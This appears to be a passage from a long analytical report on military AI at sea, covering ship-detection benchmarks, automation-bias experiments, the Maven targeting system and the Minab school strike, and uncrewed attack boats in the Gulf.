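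Software also checks AIS tracks for odd behaviour. A network trained on past voyages learns how trawlers, longliners and cargo ships typically move, so it can flag a ship whose movements do not fit its declared type. Simpler rules flag long gaps in transmission or two ships that stop side by side far from port. These flags help a coast guard decide where to send a patrol boat, though two ships side by side may be smuggling, refuelling or transferring a legal catch.

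### How well the software performed in an open test

In *xView3-SAR*, Paolo, Lin and colleagues (2022) describe a large public test of ship-detection software. They assembled 991 radar images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 satellites, covering 43.2 million square kilometres and containing 243,018 labelled objects. Some labels came from automated detection and matching with AIS, some from trained analysts who marked the images by eye, and 39 per cent from both. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and Global Fishing Watch then ran a competition from August to November 2021. More than 2,000 people took part, and the organisers scored the final entries on images they had withheld.

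The main measure was the F1 score, which combines recall, the share of real objects that the software finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are real. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it is high only when both are high. The winning entry scored 0.77 for all objects and 0.53 for objects within two kilometres of the shore. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.77 would mean that the software missed 23 in 100 real objects and that 23 in 100 of its detections were false. Near the shore, both figures would be 47 in 100.

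The same entry was better at sorting objects than at finding them. It scored 0.94 for telling vessels from fixed structures such as oil platforms, and 0.84 for picking out fishing vessels. The organisers calculated the 0.94 only from detections for which they had vessel information, so it excludes boats the software never found.

Every competitor had trouble near shorelines, where rocks, piers and bridges can look like boats and radar echoes bounce between the land and nearby structures. Paolo and colleagues noted that no competitor had developed a method specifically for this problem. Out at sea, wind roughens the surface and brightens the background, which can hide a weak echo.

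Small boats are a more basic difficulty because Sentinel-1 images have a resolution of about 20 metres, and most of the vessels in the test were less than 40 metres long. A 12-metre boat may occupy little more than one pixel, and a wooden hull returns a much weaker echo than a steel one. The fast boats that worry a warship's crew are often this small and close to a coast, where the winning software did worst.

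The images came from European waters and West Africa, and Paolo and colleagues acknowledge that these images may not represent vessels elsewhere. A navy that wanted to use the software in the Persian Gulf would have to test it there first. The labels were also imperfect, because analysts can mistake a rock for a boat. An entry that found a real boat the analysts had missed would presumably have lost points for it.

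The winning software took about 13 minutes to process one image, which is quick enough for fisheries patrols, but even a pair of Sentinel-1 satellites returns to the same waters only every six days. The satellites can show where untracked boats gather, but they cannot follow one towards a warship. The warship must use its own radar and cameras for that, and their error rates may be quite different.

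These scores are from 2021, and current detectors are probably better, but sellers' announcements are a poor way to judge how much. SEA.AI's press release in Naval News cites more than 1,300 systems in service and more than eight years of data gathered at sea, but neither figure measures how often its cameras miss a boat.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better detector would face the problem that Patriot had in 2003, when real missiles were rare compared with friendly flights. Suppose that software monitors 10,000 contacts, of which 20 are hostile. If it flags 95 per cent of the hostile contacts, it catches 19 and misses one. If it also flags 2 per cent of the 9,980 harmless contacts, it raises about 200 false alarms. Only about 9 per cent of its roughly 219 alarms are then correct.

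Suppose a person checks every alarm and confirms 95 per cent of the real ones. The quality of the final list then depends mostly on how many false alarms that person rejects.

| Stage | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 19 | 200 | 9% |
| After a checker who rejects 90% of false alarms | 18 | 20 | 47% |
| After a checker who rejects 50% of false alarms | 18 | 100 | 15% |

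The careful checker helps a lot, but a commander who attacked everything on the resulting list would still hit more harmless contacts than hostile ones. Each checker also wrongly dismisses about one real attacker, in addition to the one the software missed.

If 2,000 of the 10,000 contacts were hostile, as they might be in a mass drone attack, 92 per cent of the same software's alarms would be right. Operators who learned to trust it in that battle could then keep trusting it on a routine patrol, where nine alarms in ten are false.

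The example also overstates what the software can do by assuming that it can recognise hostility. Competitors in the xView3 test had to find vessels, estimate their length and say whether they were fishing vessels. The test did not score them on judging what a crew intends to do, and a sharper image would not reveal that. A checker who sees only the image and the label therefore has little basis for rejecting a false alarm.

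### What people do with wrong advice

Experiments can test whether real checkers resemble the careful one or the weak one. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used set features to decide whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft were hidden.

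After answering, participants usually received a suggestion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The researchers chose at random whether the suggestion was right. Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with a suggestion.

The chance of switching after AI advice varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI. In the researchers' model, it was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge makes them more discerning. The 16 per cent figure is the least certain, because three-quarters of the participants scored in roughly the bottom third of the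 scale and very few scored near the top.

The study also measured how often participants switched answers, not how often they were wrong. It counted a participant who corrected a mistake on good advice the same way as one who abandoned a right answer on bad advice. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help. The 23 per cent figure also covers rounds in which the suggestion matched the participant's first answer, so the share who switched when the suggestion contradicted them was presumably higher.

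Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, separated good switches from bad ones and used military participants. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main test used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

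Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, experience with AI and attitudes towards it, they estimated that the cadets followed the advice in 8.3 per cent of their answers and the public in 18.2 per cent.

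Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine even when it is reliable. The figure calls for caution because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who was already right had no correction to reject. The cadets played five easier rounds each, and about 44 per cent of all rounds came with AI advice, which implies roughly 519 easier rounds with advice. The comparison covers 516, nearly all of them.

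The researchers cite the Vincennes as a historical example of algorithm aversion because, they say, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner. This overstates Aegis's role, since it could not identify an aircraft's type.

The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, but it does not show that military training caused it. The cadets answered three years after the public, and by then chatbots had made AI much more familiar. They were also better at the task, with 77 per cent of practice answers correct against 52 per cent for the public. Adjusting for practice scores helps account for this difference, but the groups also differed in nationality, and only 45 per cent of the cadets who received the invitation completed the survey. Neither group included experienced watch officers.

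People deferred to AI much more often when they could not check the answer. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulations of drone strikes, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 people online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

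A robot then gave an opinion that the researchers had chosen at random. It introduced itself as fallible and left the decision to the participant, who could change the identification before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second, but they almost never did so when it agreed.

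Following the robot made participants much less accurate. In the first experiment, 72 per cent of initial identifications were right, but only 54 per cent were right after the robot disagreed. In the second, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed their identifications in 68 per cent of cases with a humanlike robot and 65 per cent with a machine that communicated only through a text box during the task.

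Some of this deference was understandable. Participants who deferred to the robot had initially been about 50 per cent confident, compared with about 66 per cent for those who kept their own answers. In the online experiment, they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Their mistake was to assume it was skilled without evidence. They received no feedback, so they could not discover that its advice was random.

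Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their memory task does not resemble real target identification, and they did not test military operators. The result is most relevant to an operator who glimpses a contact, cannot look again and has no record of how often the software has been right. That operator would probably be more like the weak checker in the example than the careful one.

Participants' ability to check the advice may explain much of the gap between these results and those from the aircraft task, but the evidence is indirect. The experiments also differed in their advisers, participants and methods of counting. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, hiding more of the aircraft and allowing less time raised switching by only about three percentage points.

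People do not necessarily become more resistant to a machine's advice after working with it for longer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. The cadets then faced an invented wartime dilemma, with five options ranging from saving soldiers to saving civilians. After advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser.

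The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of the 30 who had moved changed their choice again. The study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have reconsidered anyway. There was also no correct answer, so Tossell and colleagues could measure influence but not error. Still, half of these cadets changed their answer after one recommendation, and a commander's view of how many civilian deaths are acceptable matters at least as much as the label on a contact.

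People may keep repeating a faulty classifier's mistakes after it is turned off. In a non-military classification task in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same kind of mistake after its help ended, and extended it to ambiguous items. The researchers thought that participants had learned a faulty rule from the AI's answers. A watch team that turns off a faulty classifier may therefore need retraining.

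All of these experiments tested what people do with advice, so they leave out a common problem at sea, where a detector misses a boat and gives no advice. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design could not measure such errors of omission. An approval step does not protect against them, because no alarm reaches the operator.

### Which remedies researchers have tested

Training has the most support, though the evidence is limited. After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which put naval teams into simulated combat information centres. Its researchers trained team members to check and correct one another, and reported better performance in the simulations. The work is valuable because it involved whole teams, while newer experiments mostly tested one person with one adviser, but it predates machine-learning classifiers.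 The West Point results are consistent with the idea that training helps, but a proper test would randomly assign similar people to receive training or not.

Operators may also need to see the machine fail during training. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. As engineers reduce the software's errors, operators get less practice at catching the ones that remain.

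The evidence is mixed on whether showing uncertainty helps people catch errors. The West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively as when it was still in testing, so they did respond to information about reliability. The comparable members of the public hardly responded to it. Holbrook's robot told everyone that it could be wrong, and most people still deferred to it. Such a general warning may be too vague to help people judge a particular contact.

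A display could instead show a separate level of confidence for each contact, as in the submarine scenario in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, but that scenario did not test whether officers make fewer mistakes. Reviewing earlier research in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) warn, however, that long explanations can overload people and make them more likely to accept the machine's answer.

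In the invented example, adding a second sensor with the same error rates would cut the 200 false alarms to about four and keep 18 of the 19 correct ones, provided the two sensors made their mistakes independently. About 82 per cent of the remaining alarms would then be right. If the second sensor also flagged half of the first one's false alarms, the share would be 15 per cent, no better than with the weak checker. Such overlap could occur when a teenager speeds towards a warship, because a radar rule and a camera classifier would both correctly register a small, fast boat. A radio call to the boat is slower but provides a different kind of evidence. None of the experiments on human checkers tested a second sensor.

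Experiments suggest that asking for a person's judgment before showing them advice is not a sufficient safeguard by itself, although the proposal is popular and people sometimes treat it as one. Horowitz and Kahn, Holbrook's team, Tossell's team and the West Point researchers all recorded participants' own answers before giving advice, and many participants still changed their answers. Asking first may be better than showing the advice first, but none of these studies compared the two orders.

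Holbrook and colleagues propose stronger versions, such as a compulsory period of thought before the advice appears, or advice that appears only on request, but they tested neither. They point to an experiment by Buçinca and others in which steps meant to make people think harder reduced overreliance on AI, but the participants were planning healthy meals, without the danger or time pressure of a missile attack. On a warship, a compulsory pause would use up some of the few minutes available, so a navy would need to test it with trained crews under time pressure.

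## The Maven Smart System and the approval of targets

In most of the automation-bias experiments, volunteers had seconds to judge each picture. A headquarters planning an air campaign may have days or weeks, but it has to approve hundreds of targets. The American armed forces now prepare many of their targets in the Maven Smart System, software that the government owns and Palantir develops. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps for commanders and analysts, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

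### From drone video to target lists

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Contractors trained neural networks on hand-labelled frames, and the networks drew boxes around vehicles, people and buildings in new footage. An analyst decided what each box meant. Google supplied some of the software and said the software only flagged images for people to review. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the work, and in 2018 the company decided not to renew its contract.

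Palantir later became the main supplier, and the project grew from a labelling tool into a system for running operations. Staff can now use one map to see the objects that software has marked in several feeds, nominate one as a target, compare the weapons within reach and send the details to the unit that will fire. Maven draws on more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

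In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary called for the forces to integrate Maven, and the decision was due to take effect by the end of September, according to Infostart's *Már a mesterséges intelligenciát is hadrendbe állítja az amerikai hadsereg* (2026). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October. About 5,500 Marines had used it in one month that summer.

Putting these jobs in one program saves staff from copying details between offices, a step that can introduce errors in coordinates. It may also remove chances for a second office to take a fresh look at the target.

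### The path of one target

The table shows the usual American steps for a planned strike, using the example of sinking a missile boat moored in an enemy harbour. The names and order of the steps vary between headquarters.

| Step | What software can do | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Mark a hull in a satellite image | An analyst confirms that it is a missile boat and records it |
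| Development | Collect reports and coordinates in one file | A targeteer, a specialist in preparing targets, sets out why the boat matters |
| Vetting | Compare the file with other sources | Intelligence staff accept or reject the evidence |
| Validation | Check the location against a no-strike list | Operations staff, advised by a lawyer, confirm that the attack would be lawful and within the rules of engagement |
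| Matching | Suggest a weapon and estimate damage nearby | Planners choose the weapon, the aim point and the time |
| Approval | Display the file and a ranked list | The commander, or someone with delegated authority, approves the attack |
| Launch | Send coordinates to the weapon | The crew fires on the commander's order |

Officials told Bloomberg that Maven is used after the first intelligence inputs and before the later reviews. For an urgent target, such as a rocket launcher that is about to move, fewer people make the same decisions in minutes.

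At least seven people may handle the file, but they do not make seven independent checks. Only the analyst and the vetting staff are sure to look at the evidence of what the object is. If the analyst recorded a ferry as a missile boat, the lawyer would consider whether a missile boat is a lawful target and conclude that it is. The launch crew receives coordinates and has almost no way to discover the mistake. Later approvers add protection only if they reconsider what the object is or look at evidence that the analyst did not have.

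### Use at sea and early measurements

In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (Centcom), the American command for the Middle East, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Bloomberg reported that Centcom had also used Maven to look for rocket launchers in Yemen and for vessels in the Red Sea, where the Houthis were attacking ships. Moore said that a person checked the result of every step involving AI. The Red Sea search shows that Maven could supply targets to the Navy, but Centcom gave no count of the vessels that the software had found, missed or mislabelled, which would be needed to judge how well it worked at sea.

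Bloomberg's reporting that year also contained the best-known accuracy figures. Soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, and less than 30 per cent for Maven in snow. These figures are more than two years old, concern tanks rather than ships, and do not include false alarms.

An officer in the same corps told Bloomberg that he could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven, against 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. A 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that the corps, using about 20 people, had matched the output of a targeting cell of some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Both figures came from a unit that was developing the system and had reason to view it favorably, and neither measured whether the targets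 were correct.

### The number of targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Terrill, officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. That figure does not separate ships from land targets, or targets that software first found from those that analysts had listed years earlier.

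This works out at an average of one target every 86 seconds or less on the first day, and about one every three minutes over the four days. These averages don't measure how long a person spent on each approval, because staff had prepared many of the targets before the war and several teams could work at once.

In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to draw up proposed targets and assess how they fitted the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review who spoke to Bloomberg. The officials did not say how long commanders then took to approve the target lists, or how many people worked on them.

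The planners in February were working to a political demand for an overwhelming first strike, whereas the crews in the shootdowns were reacting to an apparent incoming attack. Many of the planners' targets were buildings. Surprise was a military reason to hit many sites at once, since Iran could retaliate from those that survived. But a commander could have left a doubtful building off the first day's list without putting a crew in immediate danger.

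### The strike on the school in Minab

American and Israeli air strikes began at 9.45 a.m. local time, and the provincial governor said the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, was hit an hour later, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds. Bloomberg reported that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

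The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, on land that had been part of the base. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls divided the school from the base and the two had separate entrances. The school operated openly, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

*Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, by Stewart and Ali, reported that within days American investigators thought their own forces were probably responsible for the strike. On 13 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Centcom, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). Centcom, which carried out the strike, ordered the inquiry and appointed the general.

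The Pentagon has not published the result. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously and described a series of failures. American intelligence had listed the site as a Guard facility years earlier, and nobody corrected the entry. At least one analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff then entered the old classification into Maven with other potential targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

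The officials also pointed to cuts in the teams that assess risks to civilians. Hegseth had reduced several of these teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's own team from ten people to one. Nobody from such a team reviewed the Minab site, partly because commanders had left the team out of planning. At half an hour per target, one reviewer would need 500 hours, or more than 12 ordinary working weeks, to review 1,000 targets, while ten reviewers would need a little over one week. The officials were not sure that a review would have caught the mistake, but reviews usually included mapping the civilian surroundings, and such a map should show a school with a painted playground.

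The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts created by the UN Human Rights Council, reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile that was aimed at the base next door and missed.

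*UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), published on the anti-war site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission as saying that the United States acted "with the requisite mental element of recklessness". This means that American forces aimed at the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian, and went ahead without doing enough to find out. Some coverage shortened this to the broader claim that the United States had deliberately attacked a school.

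The mission reported that American forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not verify it adequately, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg mentioned only an old classification. Both accounts could be true, since a report about a commander would have seemed more believable at a place that the database listed as a Guard facility.

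The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's findings, as Gulf News reported in *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, but they criticized the Human Rights Council rather than the evidence. Rona (2026) made a more useful criticism in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, arguing that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. Recklessness depends on what people knew, and the mission did not have the Pentagon's files.

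### Whether AI contributed

The evidence about Maven's role is limited. According to the officials, the false classification passed through Maven, and some Centcom staff relied too much on its AI, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nobody had shown its software to be at fault.

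People had recorded the school as a military site years earlier, and no public evidence shows that an algorithm classified it as one. It is also not known whether software or a staff member put the site on the first day's list, whether any image-recognition program examined the building, or what the approving commander saw. Amnesty International UK's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* sensibly asked investigators to establish how AI "may have been employed" at each step, without assuming that it was.

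NDTV's *"Will Find You": Iran Threatens 2 US Officers Who "Ordered" Minab Attack* (2026) reports that a former CIA director said he believed the decision was a human one with help from AI, but does not report the basis for his belief. NDTV presented his remark as a rejection of the reports of over-reliance on AI, but a person can decide to attack and still rely too much on software, as several volunteers in the drone experiments did.

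The failure can be used to argue for more automation as well as less. A program that joins databases ought to find information like the 2019 note, which was in an unconnected system, and several targeting experts have suggested automatic checks against public sites such as Google Maps. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for contradictions, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some. Such a check seems worth having, but if staff come to treat a file without a warning as verified, they will repeat the mistake that the officials described, although they will have better grounds for confidence than before.

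Whether the old entry reached the commander through Maven or on paper makes little difference to the responsibility of the United States as a state, but it could matter a great deal for individuals. The analyst who saw the change apparently had no part in approving the target, and the people who approved it may never have seen the analyst's note. A prosecutor would have to show that a particular person knew of the risk. Iran has blamed and threatened two officers of the destroyer that it says launched the missiles, although the officials' account places the errors well before launch.

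In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that they intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It had apparently not appeared in the first days after the vote. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. That deadline may be weak because it starts only at completion, and the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on, though officials say it has been all but complete for months.

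### The records that would settle the dispute over approval

The Pentagon's position, as an official put it in a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, is that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Palantir says the same of Maven. Nothing public about the Iran war contradicts this, though in its revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 the military also foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them.

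Critics mostly accept that a person approves the targets but doubt that the approval means much. Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, argues that when software cuts a decision from hours to seconds, it leaves less time for deliberation and legal review, and commanders tend to trust the output. He wants tamper-resistant records of every input and decision so that investigators can reconstruct a failure and trace it to named people.

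Both sides describe the same approvals, and a few records would show which is closer to the truth. The first should record how long each approver spent on each target and what that person opened, including whether they looked at the image or only at the summary. An average for the whole headquarters would be useless. If one officer approved 1,000 targets in a ten-hour day, each target received 36 seconds, but 20 officers sharing the work would have had 12 minutes for each.

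The rejection rate alone does not show how well staff catch bad targets. If they correctly reject 10 targets out of 1,000, they have missed two if the list contained 12 bad ones, but 90 if it contained 100. A headquarters could test its staff by adding files with known errors to the list during exercises and counting how many they catch. It would also help to record why people rejected targets and at which step, because if lawyers and commanders almost never reject any, either the earlier checks are excellent or the later ones are a formality.

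For Minab, the most informative record would be the source and age of each fact in the target file. A file dated this week can still rest on a ten-year-old claim that the building is military. Combining 150 inputs on one screen makes this easier to overlook, unless the display shows when a person last examined each one. A rule requiring a recent image, checked by a named analyst, before anyone could approve a building as a target would have meant that someone had to look at the playground. The rule would also slow preparations for a large strike, so planners who wanted 1,000 targets on the first day would have had to start earlier or accept fewer.

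The Pentagon has published none of these figures for Iran. A Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require AI and autonomous systems to keep records of target-selection data and logic, and would create a repository of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). These requirements would help in this dispute only if they also covered planning software such as Maven and someone outside the chain of command could read the records. Some secrecy is justified because a target file could show an enemy how American intelligence works, but that is a weaker reason to withhold approval times and rejection rates after a campaign has ended.

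### What the suppliers will and will not allow

Palantir's reply on Minab leaves unresolved a difference between the company and its customer over who was checking the intelligence. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data in Maven, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says. Some Centcom staff apparently thought the software was checking the intelligence, while the company thought this was the government's job.

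Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, supplies tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military used them in operations against Iran. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged that decision in court.

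The Pentagon's objection has some merit, because a private company that sets conditions on military operations is making policy that voters did not choose. Anthropic can reply that a supplier knows its product's weaknesses and need not sell it for uses in which it expects the product to fail. Either way, a limit on fully autonomous weapons would not have applied to the Minab strike because, according to officials, a commander approved the target. A rule that a person must make the final decision does not specify how long that person must spend reviewing the target.

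## Uncrewed vessels in the Gulf, from surveillance to attack

After a headquarters has approved a target, uncrewed boats can carry the explosives to it. American forces first used them this way on 12 July 2026, when they sent three into an Iranian naval base. A month earlier, a boat of the same model had picked up two American soldiers from the sea. The United States has described what the boats did in both operations but has disclosed little about which decisions it left to their software.

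### Task Force 59 and its first boats

The US Navy founded Task Force 59 in Bahrain in 2021 to bring uncrewed craft and AI into its operations in the Middle East. Its early boats mainly carried sensors. One, the wind-driven Saildrone, can watch a stretch of sea for months. Military Times reported that in a 2022 exercise, uncrewed vessels identified training targets and passed the information to command centres ashore, which could then send crewed ships. In this arrangement, a wrong label might send a patrol ship on a wasted trip, but the crew would see the object for themselves before anyone used force.

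The task force moved towards weapons gradually. In an October 2023 exercise, it fired small munitions from an uncrewed boat at a target boat. In January 2024 the Navy added Task Group 59.1 for operational missions. Around that time a handful of uncrewed boats left Aqaba in Jordan to observe the "pattern of life" in the Red Sea, according to Military Times' *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (2026). Observing the pattern of life means recording which vessels usually travel where, so that staff can notice an unusual one. Contractors owned and operated most of the drones in the task force's exercises, according to Nextgov's *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (2026). This arrangement complicates the boats' legal status.

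In March 2026, nearly a month into the war with Iran, the Pentagon confirmed that it was using uncrewed speedboats for patrols. The Jerusalem Post reported that Washington had never confirmed using such boats in an active conflict, although the Navy had run robotic patrols in the Caribbean. Late that month, Task Force 59 began operating the Corsair, a 24-foot boat built by the Texas company Saronic. It can carry 1,000 pounds for about 1,000 nautical miles and reach about 35 knots.

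The Corsair has radar, cameras and satellite communications and can sail under remote supervision or by itself, according to gCaptain. In a 2024 press release quoted in TWZ's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew*, Saronic wrote that a Corsair can "autonomously identify, track, follow, and intercept targets" where communications are denied. The same article describes human operators as being in the loop through a data link. Both statements can be true only if the operator's role ends or changes when the link fails.

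### The search for the helicopter crew

An Army Apache helicopter went down off Oman around 3 a.m. local time on 9 June with two soldiers aboard. President Trump said Iran had shot it down, while Centcom said it was still investigating. A Corsair reached the soldiers roughly two hours later and took them to another spot, where a helicopter hoisted them up.

People decided to send the boat. Centcom spokesman Captain Tim Hawkins said they chose it because it was close and capable, according to MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026).

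It is less clear who found the soldiers. DefenseScoop's *Autonomous Corsair maritime drone rescues US military pilots after crash near Oman* (2026) reported that the military sent the Corsair to find and recover them, and Reuters also credited the boat with finding them. Hawkins is quoted as saying only that the boat "assisted" in the rescue, picked the soldiers up and transported them. Nextgov lists help from the 82nd Airborne Division and from Air Force and Navy units, any of which might have supplied a position. The Corsair's software may have detected the two soldiers in the dark water, an operator may have seen them on a screen, or the boat may have sailed to coordinates it was given.

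The soldiers' rescue is weak evidence for trusting the software with an attack. If the software had mistaken a buoy for a person, the boat would have lost a few minutes, but an armed Corsair that mistook a fishing boat for a missile boat could kill the people aboard.

### Three boats at Bandar Abbas

The July attack hit a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas, Iran's main naval base on the Strait of Hormuz. Centcom (2026) said the attack was part of a wave of strikes on dozens of targets, meant to protect shipping in the strait. A short video, filmed from an aircraft and from one of the boats, shows the boats approaching the pier. The target was a docked Ghadir-class midget submarine, according to Naval News' *CENTCOM Deploys Saronic Corsair USV Against Iranian Submarine At Bandar Abbas*. The video ends at the explosions and does not show the damage.

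The Aviationist (2026) reported that a defence official had told USNI News that Centcom ran the attack itself, without Task Force 59 or the Navy. So the move from surveillance to attack came when another command took the type of boat that the surveillance unit had been using and sent it out with explosives.

A submarine at a naval base is a lawful target by its nature, and people evidently chose the base, since the strike was part of a larger plan. Neither the announcement nor the caption to Centcom's *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026) mentions who or what steered the boats over the last few hundred metres. According to Sandboxx, Corsairs can operate autonomously, in swarms or by remote control, with a person making some of the decisions. The video is consistent with at least four control arrangements.

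| How the boats may have found the target | What the operator would have decided | Type of weapon under the US definitions |
|---|---|---|
| An operator steered by camera until impact | The route, the target and the moment of impact | Remotely controlled |
| Software steered to fixed coordinates | The target, before launch | Semi-autonomous |
| An operator marked the submarine in the camera picture, and software steered to it | The target, during the approach | Semi-autonomous |
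| Software searched the harbour and picked a vessel | The harbour and the kind of target | Autonomous |

The onboard footage suggests that the boat had a working link during its approach, since the pictures must have reached someone before the boat exploded. An operator could therefore have watched and perhaps steered, though a boat can also send video without accepting commands.

It would also help to know whether anyone could still call the boats off. At 35 knots, a boat covers a kilometre in about 55 seconds. If a launch carrying dockworkers had crossed in front of the pier, an operator with a live picture and an abort command might have had time to turn the boat away, while a boat steering to coordinates would probably have carried on.

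The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* inferred from the daylight approach that the base was poorly defended by then and a suitable place to test a new weapon. If so, the link may have worked because Iran was unable to jam it, and the attack reveals little about how a Corsair behaves when jammed.

Boats are also slower than cruise missiles, which reach most targets within two hours. The Corsairs' starting point is undisclosed, but a boat takes ten hours to travel 350 nautical miles at 35 knots. In that time, a submarine can leave its dock and a civilian vessel can take its place. Someone then has to check the target again shortly before impact or accept the consequences of acting on a ten-hour-old decision.

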